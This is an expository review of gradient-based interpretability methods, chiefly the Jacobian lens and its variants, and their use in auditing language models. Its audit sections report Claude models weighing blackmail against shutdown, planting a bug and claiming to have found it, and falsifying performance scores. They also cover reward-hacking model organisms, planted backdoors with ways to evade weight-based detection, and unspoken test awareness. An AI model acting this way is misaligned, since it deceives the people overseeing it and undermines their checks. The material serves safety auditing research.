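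Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Heavy tails can make the average slope differ from the least-squares slope. For f(h) = h³, both slopes are 3 if h is standard normal, but if h follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1, the average slope is 6 and the least-squares slope is 12. The least-squares slope is larger because extreme values have more influence on a regression, while the average slope weights each value only by how often it occurs.

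Yan and colleagues address this problem by deriving the exact difference between B and the average Jacobian, which depends on how the output varies with the distribution's departure from normality. They also estimate the error in Qwen3-8B and find that it shrinks in layers closer to the output. The regression reading is therefore most accurate in late layers, where the logit lens also works well.

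The comparison with the tuned lens also counts against the regression reading in earlier layers. The tuned lens is a fitted linear map, yet in the first third of the network its token directions are nearly at right angles to those of the Jacobian lens. This evidence is indirect, because the tuned lens is trained to match next-token probabilities rather than future residual streams. The output also depends on the rest of the text, so it isn't a function of h alone, a difficulty Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge when they use Stein's lemma for a related method. The regression reading seems to be a useful approximation near the output, but it doesn't seem to explain why the lens finds intermediate steps.

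Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to J. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total squared size, mainly pairs where t′ is close to t and pairs that involve a few influential tokens. Building the lens from only the largest 20 per cent of pairs raised its score for finding intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks, though it didn't help on two-step questions. Keeping only the largest 1 per cent lowered the score to 16.5. So the average over all positions includes a good deal of noise, but discarding nearly all the pairs also loses useful effects.

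### The Jacobian of a single input

Working with one input at a time avoids cancellation between texts. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) finds one matrix for each token of a given input. Together, these matrices reproduce the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The method freezes the divisor in each normalisation, the gates in the activation functions and the attention weights at their values for that input. The frozen network is linear in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the first layer. Its derivative is called the detached Jacobian.

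A detached Jacobian reproduces the output at one input, whereas an ordinary Jacobian predicts how the output responds to a small change in the input. The Swish function, x · sigmoid(x), shows the difference. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid gives a slope of 0.881, and 0.881 × 2 is exactly the output. The ordinary slope is 1.09, which would give 2.18. But if x rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the ordinary slope predicts, while the frozen slope predicts only 0.088.

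For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the detached Jacobian has only a few large singular values. Its leading output directions correspond to candidate next words such as "most" and "one". Its input directions correspond to words in the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with some words that have no clear connection to the prompt. These singular vectors describe one prediction, so Golden has to recompute them for every text.

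The singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian are fixed for each layer and describe which changes have a consistent effect across texts. They aren't labelled with words, but Ostrow and colleagues show that each token direction is a mixture of them, weighted by the singular values and by how closely each output direction matches the token's row of the unembedding.

Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, used the singular vectors without the tokens. They divided the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream into 1,536 "live" ones, with the largest singular values, and 768 "quiet" ones. Discarding the quiet part improved simple concept detectors on one benchmark but gave more mixed results on another. Noroozi and colleagues warn that quiet directions may still carry meaning or matter in some contexts. The truth coordinate in the two-context example, for example, would be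 completely quiet.

### Lenses with different gradients

The R-lens keeps the averaging but changes the backward pass. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight open models, it treats the divisor in each normalisation and the sigmoid in each gate as constants, much as Golden does. Where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, it halves the gradient. For example, the gradient of y = x · x at x = 3 is 6. Halving it gives 3, which multiplied by x equals the output, 9. These rules apply only to the gradients, so the model's outputs don't change.

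The collection's creators report that the R-lens gives cleaner readouts in early layers. However, it no longer measures the true response to a small change, for the same reason that the frozen Swish slope doesn't. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) adds that the R-lens and the Jacobian lens assign directions to the same tokens in the same space, but may score those tokens differently.

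The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey also addresses the mixing of contexts. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and adds up the eight averages with weights that can be negative. It uses modified gradients like those of the R-lens. It sets the weights so that the lens reveals known intermediate steps on a set of practice questions. For example, when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the intermediate step is the heart.

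The result is again one matrix per layer, but it now depends on labelled questions, and with negative weights it isn't an average response over any set of texts. It may be better for finding concepts but harder to interpret as a measurement. In the two-context example, clustering would help if the "right" and "wrong" questions fell into different clusters with different weights. If the weights were equal, the effect would cancel again.

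The basic lens does not depend on the transformer's design. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) applies it to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention as a transformer does.

### Concepts longer than one token

All of these lenses label concepts with single tokens, so for "photosynthesis" the Jacobian lens can show only a fragment such as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues found that averaging the scores of a word's separate tokens didn't help on questions whose intermediate concepts were up to four tokens long.

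Their template lens gives a direction to each of about 12,700 words, including long ones. For each word, Claude writes passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The direction is

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(m − m̄),

where m is the average activation at the end of those passages, m̄ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This lens found "photosynthesis", and swapping its direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German.

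The template lens uses no gradients. Stein's lemma suggests it should approximate the Jacobian lens, and the two perform about equally well on single-token concepts. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. It also needs a few hundred passes through the model for every word, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

To remove that last requirement, the researchers trained a second model to propose phrases whose template directions add up to a given activation. For an email in a fictional blackmail scenario, this oracle lens produced "personal leverage over him", where the Jacobian lens could show only "black". The phrases explained 31 per cent of the activations' variance after whitening. Phrases can also show how concepts relate, whereas a list of single tokens such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has linked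 the number to the spider.

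## What have averaged Jacobians found in audits of language models?

Auditors have used the Jacobian lens to find signs of strategic reasoning, awareness of being tested and hidden objectives in language models whose answers gave little hint of them. Most of these findings come from Anthropic, whose researchers usually knew beforehand what the model had done or what had been planted in its training. Independent results are mixed. The lens was poor at identifying which prompts a model had recognised as tests, but a later version helped expose planted backdoors. The published audits give little evidence of how often the lens shows alarming words when nothing is wrong.

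### The blackmail scenario

In one audit from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's email assistant. It reads that an executive is having an affair, then that the same executive plans to shut it down that day. The researchers read the lens before the model had written anything. Over the emails about the affair, the words it listed included "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail". Over the shutdown announcement, they included "threat", "survival" and "preservation", and just before the model's turn, "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

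Anyone who read these emails might think of blackmail, so the words from the lens show that the model understood the situation but not that it was planning blackmail. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model represented the scenario as a possible test.

To test whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers chose 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", from those that had reached the lens's top 20 somewhere in six versions of the scenario. They then removed these tokens' directions from the residual stream at every position, across the middle and later layers where the lists are readable, and ran the model 30 times on each version.

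| | Unmodified model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the removal had no effect, all 13 attempts would occur in the modified runs only about once in 10,000 times. So the removal very probably changed the model's behaviour on these six prompts. In most of the modified runs the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

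It is less clear why the behaviour changed. The direction for "fake" by construction makes the model more likely to write "fake", so removing it would reduce the stated awareness even if the model still recognised the test. What the model writes in its reasoning influences its decisions, so the blackmail may have increased because the model no longer wrote that it was being tested. Banning the words from the output while leaving the activations alone would help show whether the missing words or the changed activations caused the increase. The list also includes "sham" and the fragment "fals", so the removal may have made the model less suspicious in general. The researchers chose the tokens from the same six prompts, so a new scenario would be a fairer test of the list.

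A second removal experiment is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison model. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on its principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it without asking for reflections. In one test, an agent has planted a software bug and claimed to have discovered it. The model takes over from the agent and has to summarise the progress so far. A language model graded the summaries for dishonesty from 0 to 1.

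Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase. A second test used role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. There, the removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23. It also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect was evidently not specific to the training.

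### Thoughts missing from the transcript

Other case studies come from audits of models that Anthropic had released or was preparing to release. In one, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" as the model read the search results. This suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model. An auditor with only the transcript might not have thought of that explanation.

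In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

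The transcripts already show the misconduct in these two cases. The lens adds evidence about timing and whether the model represented its action as deceptive. That evidence can be ambiguous. In a third case, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a calculator's wrong answer with the right one, but "hiding" appeared in the lens before the calculator had returned the wrong answer. The researchers trace the word to the system prompt, which described the model's tool calls as private.

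A more systematic experiment looked for unspoken disagreement. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then made it begin an answer by choosing the option it had rejected. Immediately after that choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It appeared much less strongly when they made the model choose its preferred option, state a false fact or give somebody else an implausible preference. In 88 per cent of cases, the model still went on to argue for the option it had rejected. The three comparisons make this better evidence of an unspoken reaction than a single transcript would be.

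### When an alarming word is harmless

A word in the lens shows that the model is representing a concept, but not what the model represents about that concept. In one experiment, researchers showed a model some JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens. The researchers also used a separate detector for Python code, after removing the part that overlaps with the lens. Its reading hardly changed, although real Python code shifted it by several standard deviations.

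A concept can also appear in the lens's output because the model was told not to think about it. The researchers gave a model this instruction for each of 40 concepts while it copied an unrelated sentence, and the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial. A system prompt that forbids fraud, or a request to review a bank's fraud controls, might therefore make "fraud" appear. An auditor should compare a suspicious transcript with harmless ones on the same subject before treating such a word as a sign of intent.

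### Models with planted faults

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known fault so they can check whether an auditing method finds it. One of Anthropic's model organisms learned to cheat on coding tasks by exploiting how they were scored, and then became misaligned more broadly. The researchers compared four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system, and the other half showed a test that the code had to pass.

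The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" ranked in the lens's top ten at the start of the reply. The results were clearest when they forced the reply to begin with "I".

| Checkpoint | Training | Deception words at "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary fine-tuning | Almost none |
| After documents | Synthetic documents describing ways to cheat | Many |
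| After coding | Also reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Most |
| After safety training | Also reinforcement learning on human feedback | Fewer, but still many |

One prompt asks for a function to check credit-card numbers, which gives the model no opportunity to cheat. The baseline's list contained ordinary words such as "code" and "request", while the other three lists contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". None of the checkpoints showed the signal on prompts that didn't involve code.

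The second row shows that the words were already common after the model had read about cheating but before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating, so they may reflect the subject of the documents as well as a disposition to deceive. A useful control would be a model that does not cheat but was trained on similar documents about other systems cheating.

The other organism had learned to aim for high scores from the reward models that developers use to grade answers during training. It associated high scores with certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, and it concealed this objective from users. The researchers gave it neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", questions that invited one of the quirks, and questions about itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's top 25 at the start of replies to all three kinds. The lens showed neither word in a baseline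 model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the organism.

This is a promising result, because an auditor would have little reason to expect "bias" in the activations of a model doing arithmetic. But the researchers knew the objective and counted two words that describe it. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick those words out of lists dominated by words such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and would not have learned from them which biases the model was exploiting.

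### The training recipe matters

The way researchers plant a fault also affects how easily an auditor can read it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two small language models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

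To test the Jacobian lens, the audit subtracted the original model's activations from the model organism's, averaged the differences and applied the lens to the average. It then added up the probability the lens gave to words related to the quirk. The audit also tested the logit lens, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

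For most combinations of quirk and method, some organisms were much easier to read than others. No training method consistently produced the most readable organisms. Organisms were often harder to read when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's original preference training, rather than adding it in a separate round afterwards. The first approach is closer to how a real fault might arise. Models that had learned a quirk by imitating another organism's answers were usually much harder still to read.

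The Anthropic organisms came from much larger models and more elaborate training, so these findings may not carry over to them exactly. Even so, success on one or two organisms is weak evidence that the lens would reveal a fault that arose by itself. Szablewski and colleagues also mention that teams of auditors who didn't know the reward-pleasing organism's objective had earlier identified it with other methods. A blind test like that would be more informative about the lens than counting words chosen to match the objective.

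### Finding backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour, but may have both the suspect model and the public model that somebody fine-tuned to make it. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lens to examine the difference between two such models:

1. At each layer, subtract the public model's weights from the suspect's.
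2. Find the few directions that this difference writes most strongly into the residual stream.
3. Read each direction through the public model's lens to get a ranked list of words.

If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. The prompts don't need to contain the trigger, because the method compares weights rather than responses.

They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours included giving a fixed reply, working a topic into normal answers, obeying harmful requests and taking a negative view of one person. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, and trained a second version of every model with a penalty for leaving traces on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

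The J++-lens, which combines several averaged Jacobians, ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens was less useful. It improved on the logit lens at a typical layer in ten settings, but rarely in the ranking that combined all layers, because it ranked the same irrelevant words highly at many layers.

For backdoors without the penalty, the simpler method of comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other. With the penalty, that comparison and a method based on activations largely failed, but the weight method with the J++-lens worked nearly as well as before.

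Other precautions defeat the weight methods instead. Reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change the model's function, but it makes the subtraction compare units that don't correspond. Training only the layers that read from the residual stream also hides the backdoor from these methods. No method worked against both kinds of evasion, so an auditor who expects an adversary should use more than one.

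Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one version of the harmful-request backdoor, words about refusing had seemed to reveal the backdoor. A related method had ranked the trigger near the top, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control without a backdoor. Both results came from the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. The deception words in Anthropic's organism before its coding training could have a similar explanation.

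The researchers measured the 11 successes by the rank of a word they already knew. A real auditor would not know the word in advance, and would have to recognise it among several lists per layer or give the lists to a language model to interpret.

### Measuring unspoken test awareness

Auditors would especially like to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show the problem. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 said without being asked that it was being tested only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

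Anthropic used the lens to score test awareness. The score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The researchers checked the score against labels from natural-language autoencoders, a different method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. This method uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't directly ensure that the description is true.

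At about 94,000 points in audits of Opus 4.6, the autoencoder method flagged 198 cases of unspoken test awareness. The lens score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. (AUC is another name for AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

A score with an AUC of 0.853 can produce many false alarms when its target is rare. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the unflagged points would catch about 20 per cent of the flagged ones. This would give 40 correct alarms and about 940 false ones. The score could help an auditor decide which transcripts to read first, but a single alarm would be weak evidence.

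Three further checks gave results in the expected direction:

- Steering the model towards treating a conversation as a test raised the score on all six sets of tests.
- Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets, and clearly so on eight.
- Twelve of 16 evaluations scored higher than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and ten scored higher than its internal chat conversations.

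The remaining evaluations may have been realistic enough to look like ordinary use, or the score may have missed the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers can't tell which without knowing what the model recognised in each case.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to provide that missing information. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that put the sign § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model not to mention the sign or evaluation in its reasoning. They used the sign's presence or absence in the answer to label each prompt.

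How often the model uses the sign can depend on whether it is told that it is being evaluated. On one set of harmful requests, it used the sign in 5 per cent of answers. Telling it that it was being evaluated raised this to 94 per cent, and telling it that it was not lowered it to zero. But it hardly ever used the sign on tasks that involved tools, even when told that they were evaluations.

The researchers built their lens from the original Qwen model, so it contained no information about what the sign meant. They took the lens's scores just before the model began to reason and used them to predict whether the sign would appear. The table gives the AUC for Anthropic's word list and for the researchers' own best readout, which subtracts the score for deployment words from the score for a longer list of evaluation words.

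| Prompts | Anthropic's list | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations with real users | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH, a capability benchmark | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench, on evaluation awareness | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers, on evaluation awareness | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Anthropic's list performed close to chance on three of the four sets, and neither list worked on the last set. Even the 0.777 on BBH is less impressive than it looks, because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

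The extended list still had a higher median than the best linear detector (0.661) and the best activation oracle (0.632). All three figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers report the best of several readouts and positions on the same prompts. They conclude that none of the methods is reliable yet.

The two studies measured different kinds of awareness, so this doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result. The organism's sign mainly marks questions that look like an exam, while most of Anthropic's words describe a staged situation. The organism used the sign on 99.7 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but rarely on requests that seemed designed to test its safety. Still, the comparison shows that a word list that works for one model and one kind of test can fail on another, so an auditor would need to validate the list again for each new use.

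### The lens as a tool for an automated auditor

Reading word lists by hand is slow, so Anthropic also gave the lens to an auditing agent. The agent, itself a copy of Opus 4.6, received six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had been thinking. It could request the top 25 words from one layer at any position. A language model then scored its verdicts and evidence out of ten.

On four of the six transcripts, the agent did about as well with the lens as with a natural-language autoencoder. These included a rhyming couplet that the model had planned ahead and a geometry problem on which it kept writing an answer that it internally represented as wrong. The agent did much worse with the lens on the other two. In one, the model had answered an English message in Russian, and the agent had to judge whether the model represented the user as Russian from the start, before the word "vodka"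 appeared. The agent found no Russian-related words at the positions before "vodka" and answered no, which the judge marked wrong. The average score for that transcript was 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder.

In the other case, the model's context contained a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 42 when the user asked for an odd number. The lens showed "reward", but that was too unspecific to establish whether the model represented having met a hidden goal. The averages were 4.5 and 10.0.

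The correct answers came from earlier findings with the autoencoder, which gives that method an advantage. The lens may have missed something real about the Russian reply, or the autoencoder may have been wrong. The agent also received claims to check, so the experiment measured how well the lens helps to assess hypotheses, not find them. Within those limits, the lens did well for a tool that needs so little compute.

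### Is the lens ready for use?

Some misconduct may never appear in the lens, because models can do well-practised tasks without using the token directions. For example, a model can break a line of text at the right length even though no word for that length appears in the lens. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might work the same way. The lens could also miss a plan whose central idea has no single-token name. At some positions, the lens's lists make no sense to a human reader. The researchers don't know why, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

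For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the lens is enough to detect misaligned plans, but recommend using it alongside other methods to flag transcripts for review. Petrowitsch and colleagues likewise treat a good word list as a starting point for an investigation. The evidence fits that use. The lens can suggest an explanation the auditor hadn't considered, such as a suspected prompt injection, which the auditor can then test with edited prompts, control models or removal experiments. An empty list is much weaker evidence and can't establish that a model is safe.

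The need for such tools is growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic's interpretability team has also invested in investigating misconduct after it happens, which often involves asking what the model was thinking when it acted.

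## Can gradients with respect to the weights summarise behaviour?

Gradients with respect to the weights measure how a network's output would respond if its weights changed and its input stayed the same, whereas the gradients discussed so far hold the weights fixed and vary the input or activations. Researchers have used weight gradients to group a language model's behaviours, and to find weight changes that strengthen or suppress some of those behaviours. There is less evidence that the weights most affected by these changes are the ones the model already uses to produce the behaviours.

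### One unit, two gradients

The simplest case is a single linear unit, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient with respect to the input is w, and its gradient with respect to the weights is x. Suppose w = (1, 0) and x = (1, 3), so the output is 1. The input gradient, (1, 0), shows that the output depends only on x₁. The weight gradient, (1, 3), shows that adjusting w₂ would change the output faster than adjusting w₁, although w₂ is zero and contributes nothing to the output.

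For a whole layer with input h and pre-activation z = Wh, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to z. Then

∇ₕf = Wᵀg and ∇_W f = ghᵀ.

If a second example has h′ and g′, the dot product of the two weight gradients is (g·g′)(h·h′). It is large when the two examples give the layer similar inputs and the later layers respond to its output in similar ways, so the model may process examples with similar weight gradients alike. But in the single linear unit, g is always 1, so the groups depend only on the inputs and would be the same whatever the unit had learned.

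### Grouping examples by the weights they depend on

An early method of this kind is non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation (NPEFF), which Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, apply as follows:

1. For an example x, compute the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights for every possible answer y. Average the outer products of these gradients, weighting each answer by its probability. The result is the example's Fisher matrix, F(x).
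2. Compress the gradients with a random projection, which roughly preserves their dot products. For a model with 360 million weights, this leaves about 16,000 numbers or fewer per gradient.
3. Approximate all the matrices with one shared list of directions, F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ cᵢⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ, where no coefficient c is negative.
4. For each direction, read the examples with the largest coefficients.

F(x) has the same form as the AGOP, but it averages over the possible answers to one example. If the weights change by a small amount δ, ½δᵀF(x)δ approximates how much the model's probabilities for that example change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

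Several directions can contribute to one example, whereas clustering the gradients would put each example in a single group. The full matrix F(x) matters most when there are many possible answers. With two answers and a single logit z, F(x) = p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ. This matrix contains only one direction, so the gradient of the predicted answer would work equally well. On a task with 151 answers, Matena and Raffel found that a version that needs less computation, because it uses only the predicted answer's gradient, mostly grouped examples by the model's prediction. In 87 per cent of its components, the top 16 examples all had the same predicted answer, compared with 23 per cent for the full method.

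Most components had a recognisable theme, such as trivia questions about the year somebody died. Human evaluators saw a theme in 90 per cent of the components for trivia and 78 per cent for questions sorted by topic, but in at most 3 per cent of random groups. Some components also revealed an ability that did not show in the model's answers. The model judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly only 63.8 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that added up the coefficients of components whose top examples mostly shared a correct label was right 88.7 per cent of the time, close to the 91.6 per cent the model reached with six worked examples in its prompt.

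To test whether the model depends on the directions, the researchers picked 128 of them at random for each task (32 for the task with 151 answers) and changed the weights along each one. The predictions for a component's top examples changed 12 to 45 times as much as those for random examples, depending on the task. For small steps, this follows largely from the factorisation, because if F(xᵢ) is well approximated, a step along vⱼ must have the most effect where cᵢⱼ is large. The test therefore mainly confirms that the approximation is good and still holds after decompression and for a larger step.

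Matena and Raffel acknowledge that these experiments do not prove that the model runs a particular algorithm. A harder test would use a transformer compiled from a written program, so that its algorithm is known. Even then, a component could easily match the identity of a word without showing what the program does with it, because examples that share a word give the early layers similar inputs, which makes their weight gradients similar. Components that matched the steps relating one word to another would be better evidence.

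### Decomposing what a fine-tuning set teaches

The gradient of a training example's loss is, up to sign and scale, the update that the example would contribute during training. Researchers normally use these gradients for attribution, which starts from a behaviour and looks for the training examples responsible. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes one such method, LESS, which ranks the examples in a training pool by how closely their gradients align with those of a target set chosen in advance, then fine-tunes on the top 5 per cent.

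Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, removed that requirement by decomposing the gradients of a whole fine-tuning set. The model was Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses through small added matrices with 2.2 million trainable weights. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every document.
2. Keep 50 directions in each of the 136 added modules, and rescale them so that a step of length one changes the loss by roughly the same amount in any direction. Without this, the few weights to which the loss is most sensitive would dominate.
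3. Scale each gradient to length one and approximate it as a sum of a few "atoms" from a learned list of 500.
4. Score each atom's coherence, which is the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most.
5. Convert the atom back into a change to the trainable weights.

Only five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5: short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5. Rosser describes most of the atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures. Rosser described each of the 50 most coherent atoms after reading its top documents but, unlike Matena and Raffel, did not mix in random groups. The descriptions are of kinds of task, not subjects such as science or history. Some tasks appear more than once; for example, five atoms are for writing code.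 All the gradients come from one model and may have a good deal in common, so it would help to know the coherence of 20 documents picked at random.

Rosser then added five of the atoms to the weights, each at five strengths and with both signs. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared in the answers to 100 questions, with the highest and lowest rates across the ten settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unmodified | Highest | Lowest |
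|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is the most convincing result, because a damaged model would be unlikely to produce them so consistently. The low figures are weaker evidence, since breaking the model would also lower every rate. Rosser notes that the model did lose coherence at the highest strengths of the yes-or-no atom. The study reports no comparison with random directions of the same size, which would show how much of the suppression is specific to the atom. The bulleted-list atom ranked 41st for coherence, so an auditor who kept only the most coherent atoms would have missed the one with the largest effect.

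Rosser computed the gradients on the fine-tuned model, so each one is a direction for changing the weights to fit a document even better. That direction may or may not resemble what the model has already learned from the document. If the model fits a document almost perfectly, the document's gradient is close to zero, and scaling it to length one magnifies the small remainder.

### One direction for one distinction

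An auditor who already has a distinction in mind can look for the weights that affect it. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, start from a sentence with a gap, such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". They compute the gradient of the loss for the factual word, "she", and for the counterfactual one, "he", and subtract the second from the first. Each loss is minus a logit plus a normalising term that both words share, so the shared term cancels:

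∇loss(she) − ∇loss(he) = ∇(z_he − z_she).

The difference is therefore the direction of weight change that most quickly makes the model favour "he" over "she". For a sentence about a man, the factual word is "he" and the direction reverses, so averaging over both kinds of sentence would tend to cancel it out. To keep track of the sign, an encoder compresses each factual gradient into one number h between −1 and 1, and a decoder predicts the gradient difference as hv + b. The researchers train the encoder and decoder together, then add a multiple of hv + b to the model's weights.

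If the encoder gives exactly 1 for half the sentences and −1 for the other half, the best-fitting v is the first group's average gradient difference minus the second group's, divided by two. Subtracting those averages directly would be a natural baseline, as it is for concept directions in activations.

Across seven models, h had an average correlation of 0.98 with the correct gender on new sentences. Used on its own, the rewritten model ranked ahead of the other weight-changing methods for reducing gender bias. The method did less well on race and religion, where the training sentences were noisier.

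Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, used the method to ask whether language models apply a grammatical rule. The German word for "the" depends on the gender and case of the noun, but several combinations share a form:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
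| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

Suppose a weight change makes "die" more likely where a masculine nominative calls for "der". The researchers argue that if the model works out gender and case separately, the change should affect only that combination or grammatically related ones. If the model has memorised associations with particular words, the change may also affect the feminine dative, which also uses "der" but differs in both gender and case.

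The researchers trained a separate direction for each pair of combinations, in six models with up to 3.2 billion weights. Models are usually confident of the right article, which makes the factual gradient nearly zero, so the researchers gave the encoder the gradient for the wrong article. They kept each weight change small enough to preserve at least 99 per cent of the model's score on text without articles, so most probabilities moved by less than one percentage point.

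The effects did extend to genders and cases that the directions were not learned from. In GermanBERT, one direction learned from the feminine genitive and accusative raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 points in the feminine genitive and by 0.66 points in the masculine nominative, which differs in both gender and case. In text without articles, the increase was only 0.18 points. The directions also changed many of the same weights. Among the 1,000 weights that each direction changes most, the highest overlap between any two directions for the same pair of articles was between 75 and 90 per cent, averaged over models. For a control group of directions that involve different articles, it was 39 per cent.

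Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model that applied the rule would still need some weights to turn the rule's result into the word "die". Any direction that favours "die" over "der" can act on those weights, which would produce both the spillover and the overlap. The control group doesn't rule this out, because its directions involve different words. The training doesn't rule it out either. It included sentences from the other combinations with a target of no change, which teaches the decoder to output no change for those sentences but doesn't stop the learned direction from affecting them once it is added to the weights. A compiled model that is known to apply the rule would show how much spillover to expect.

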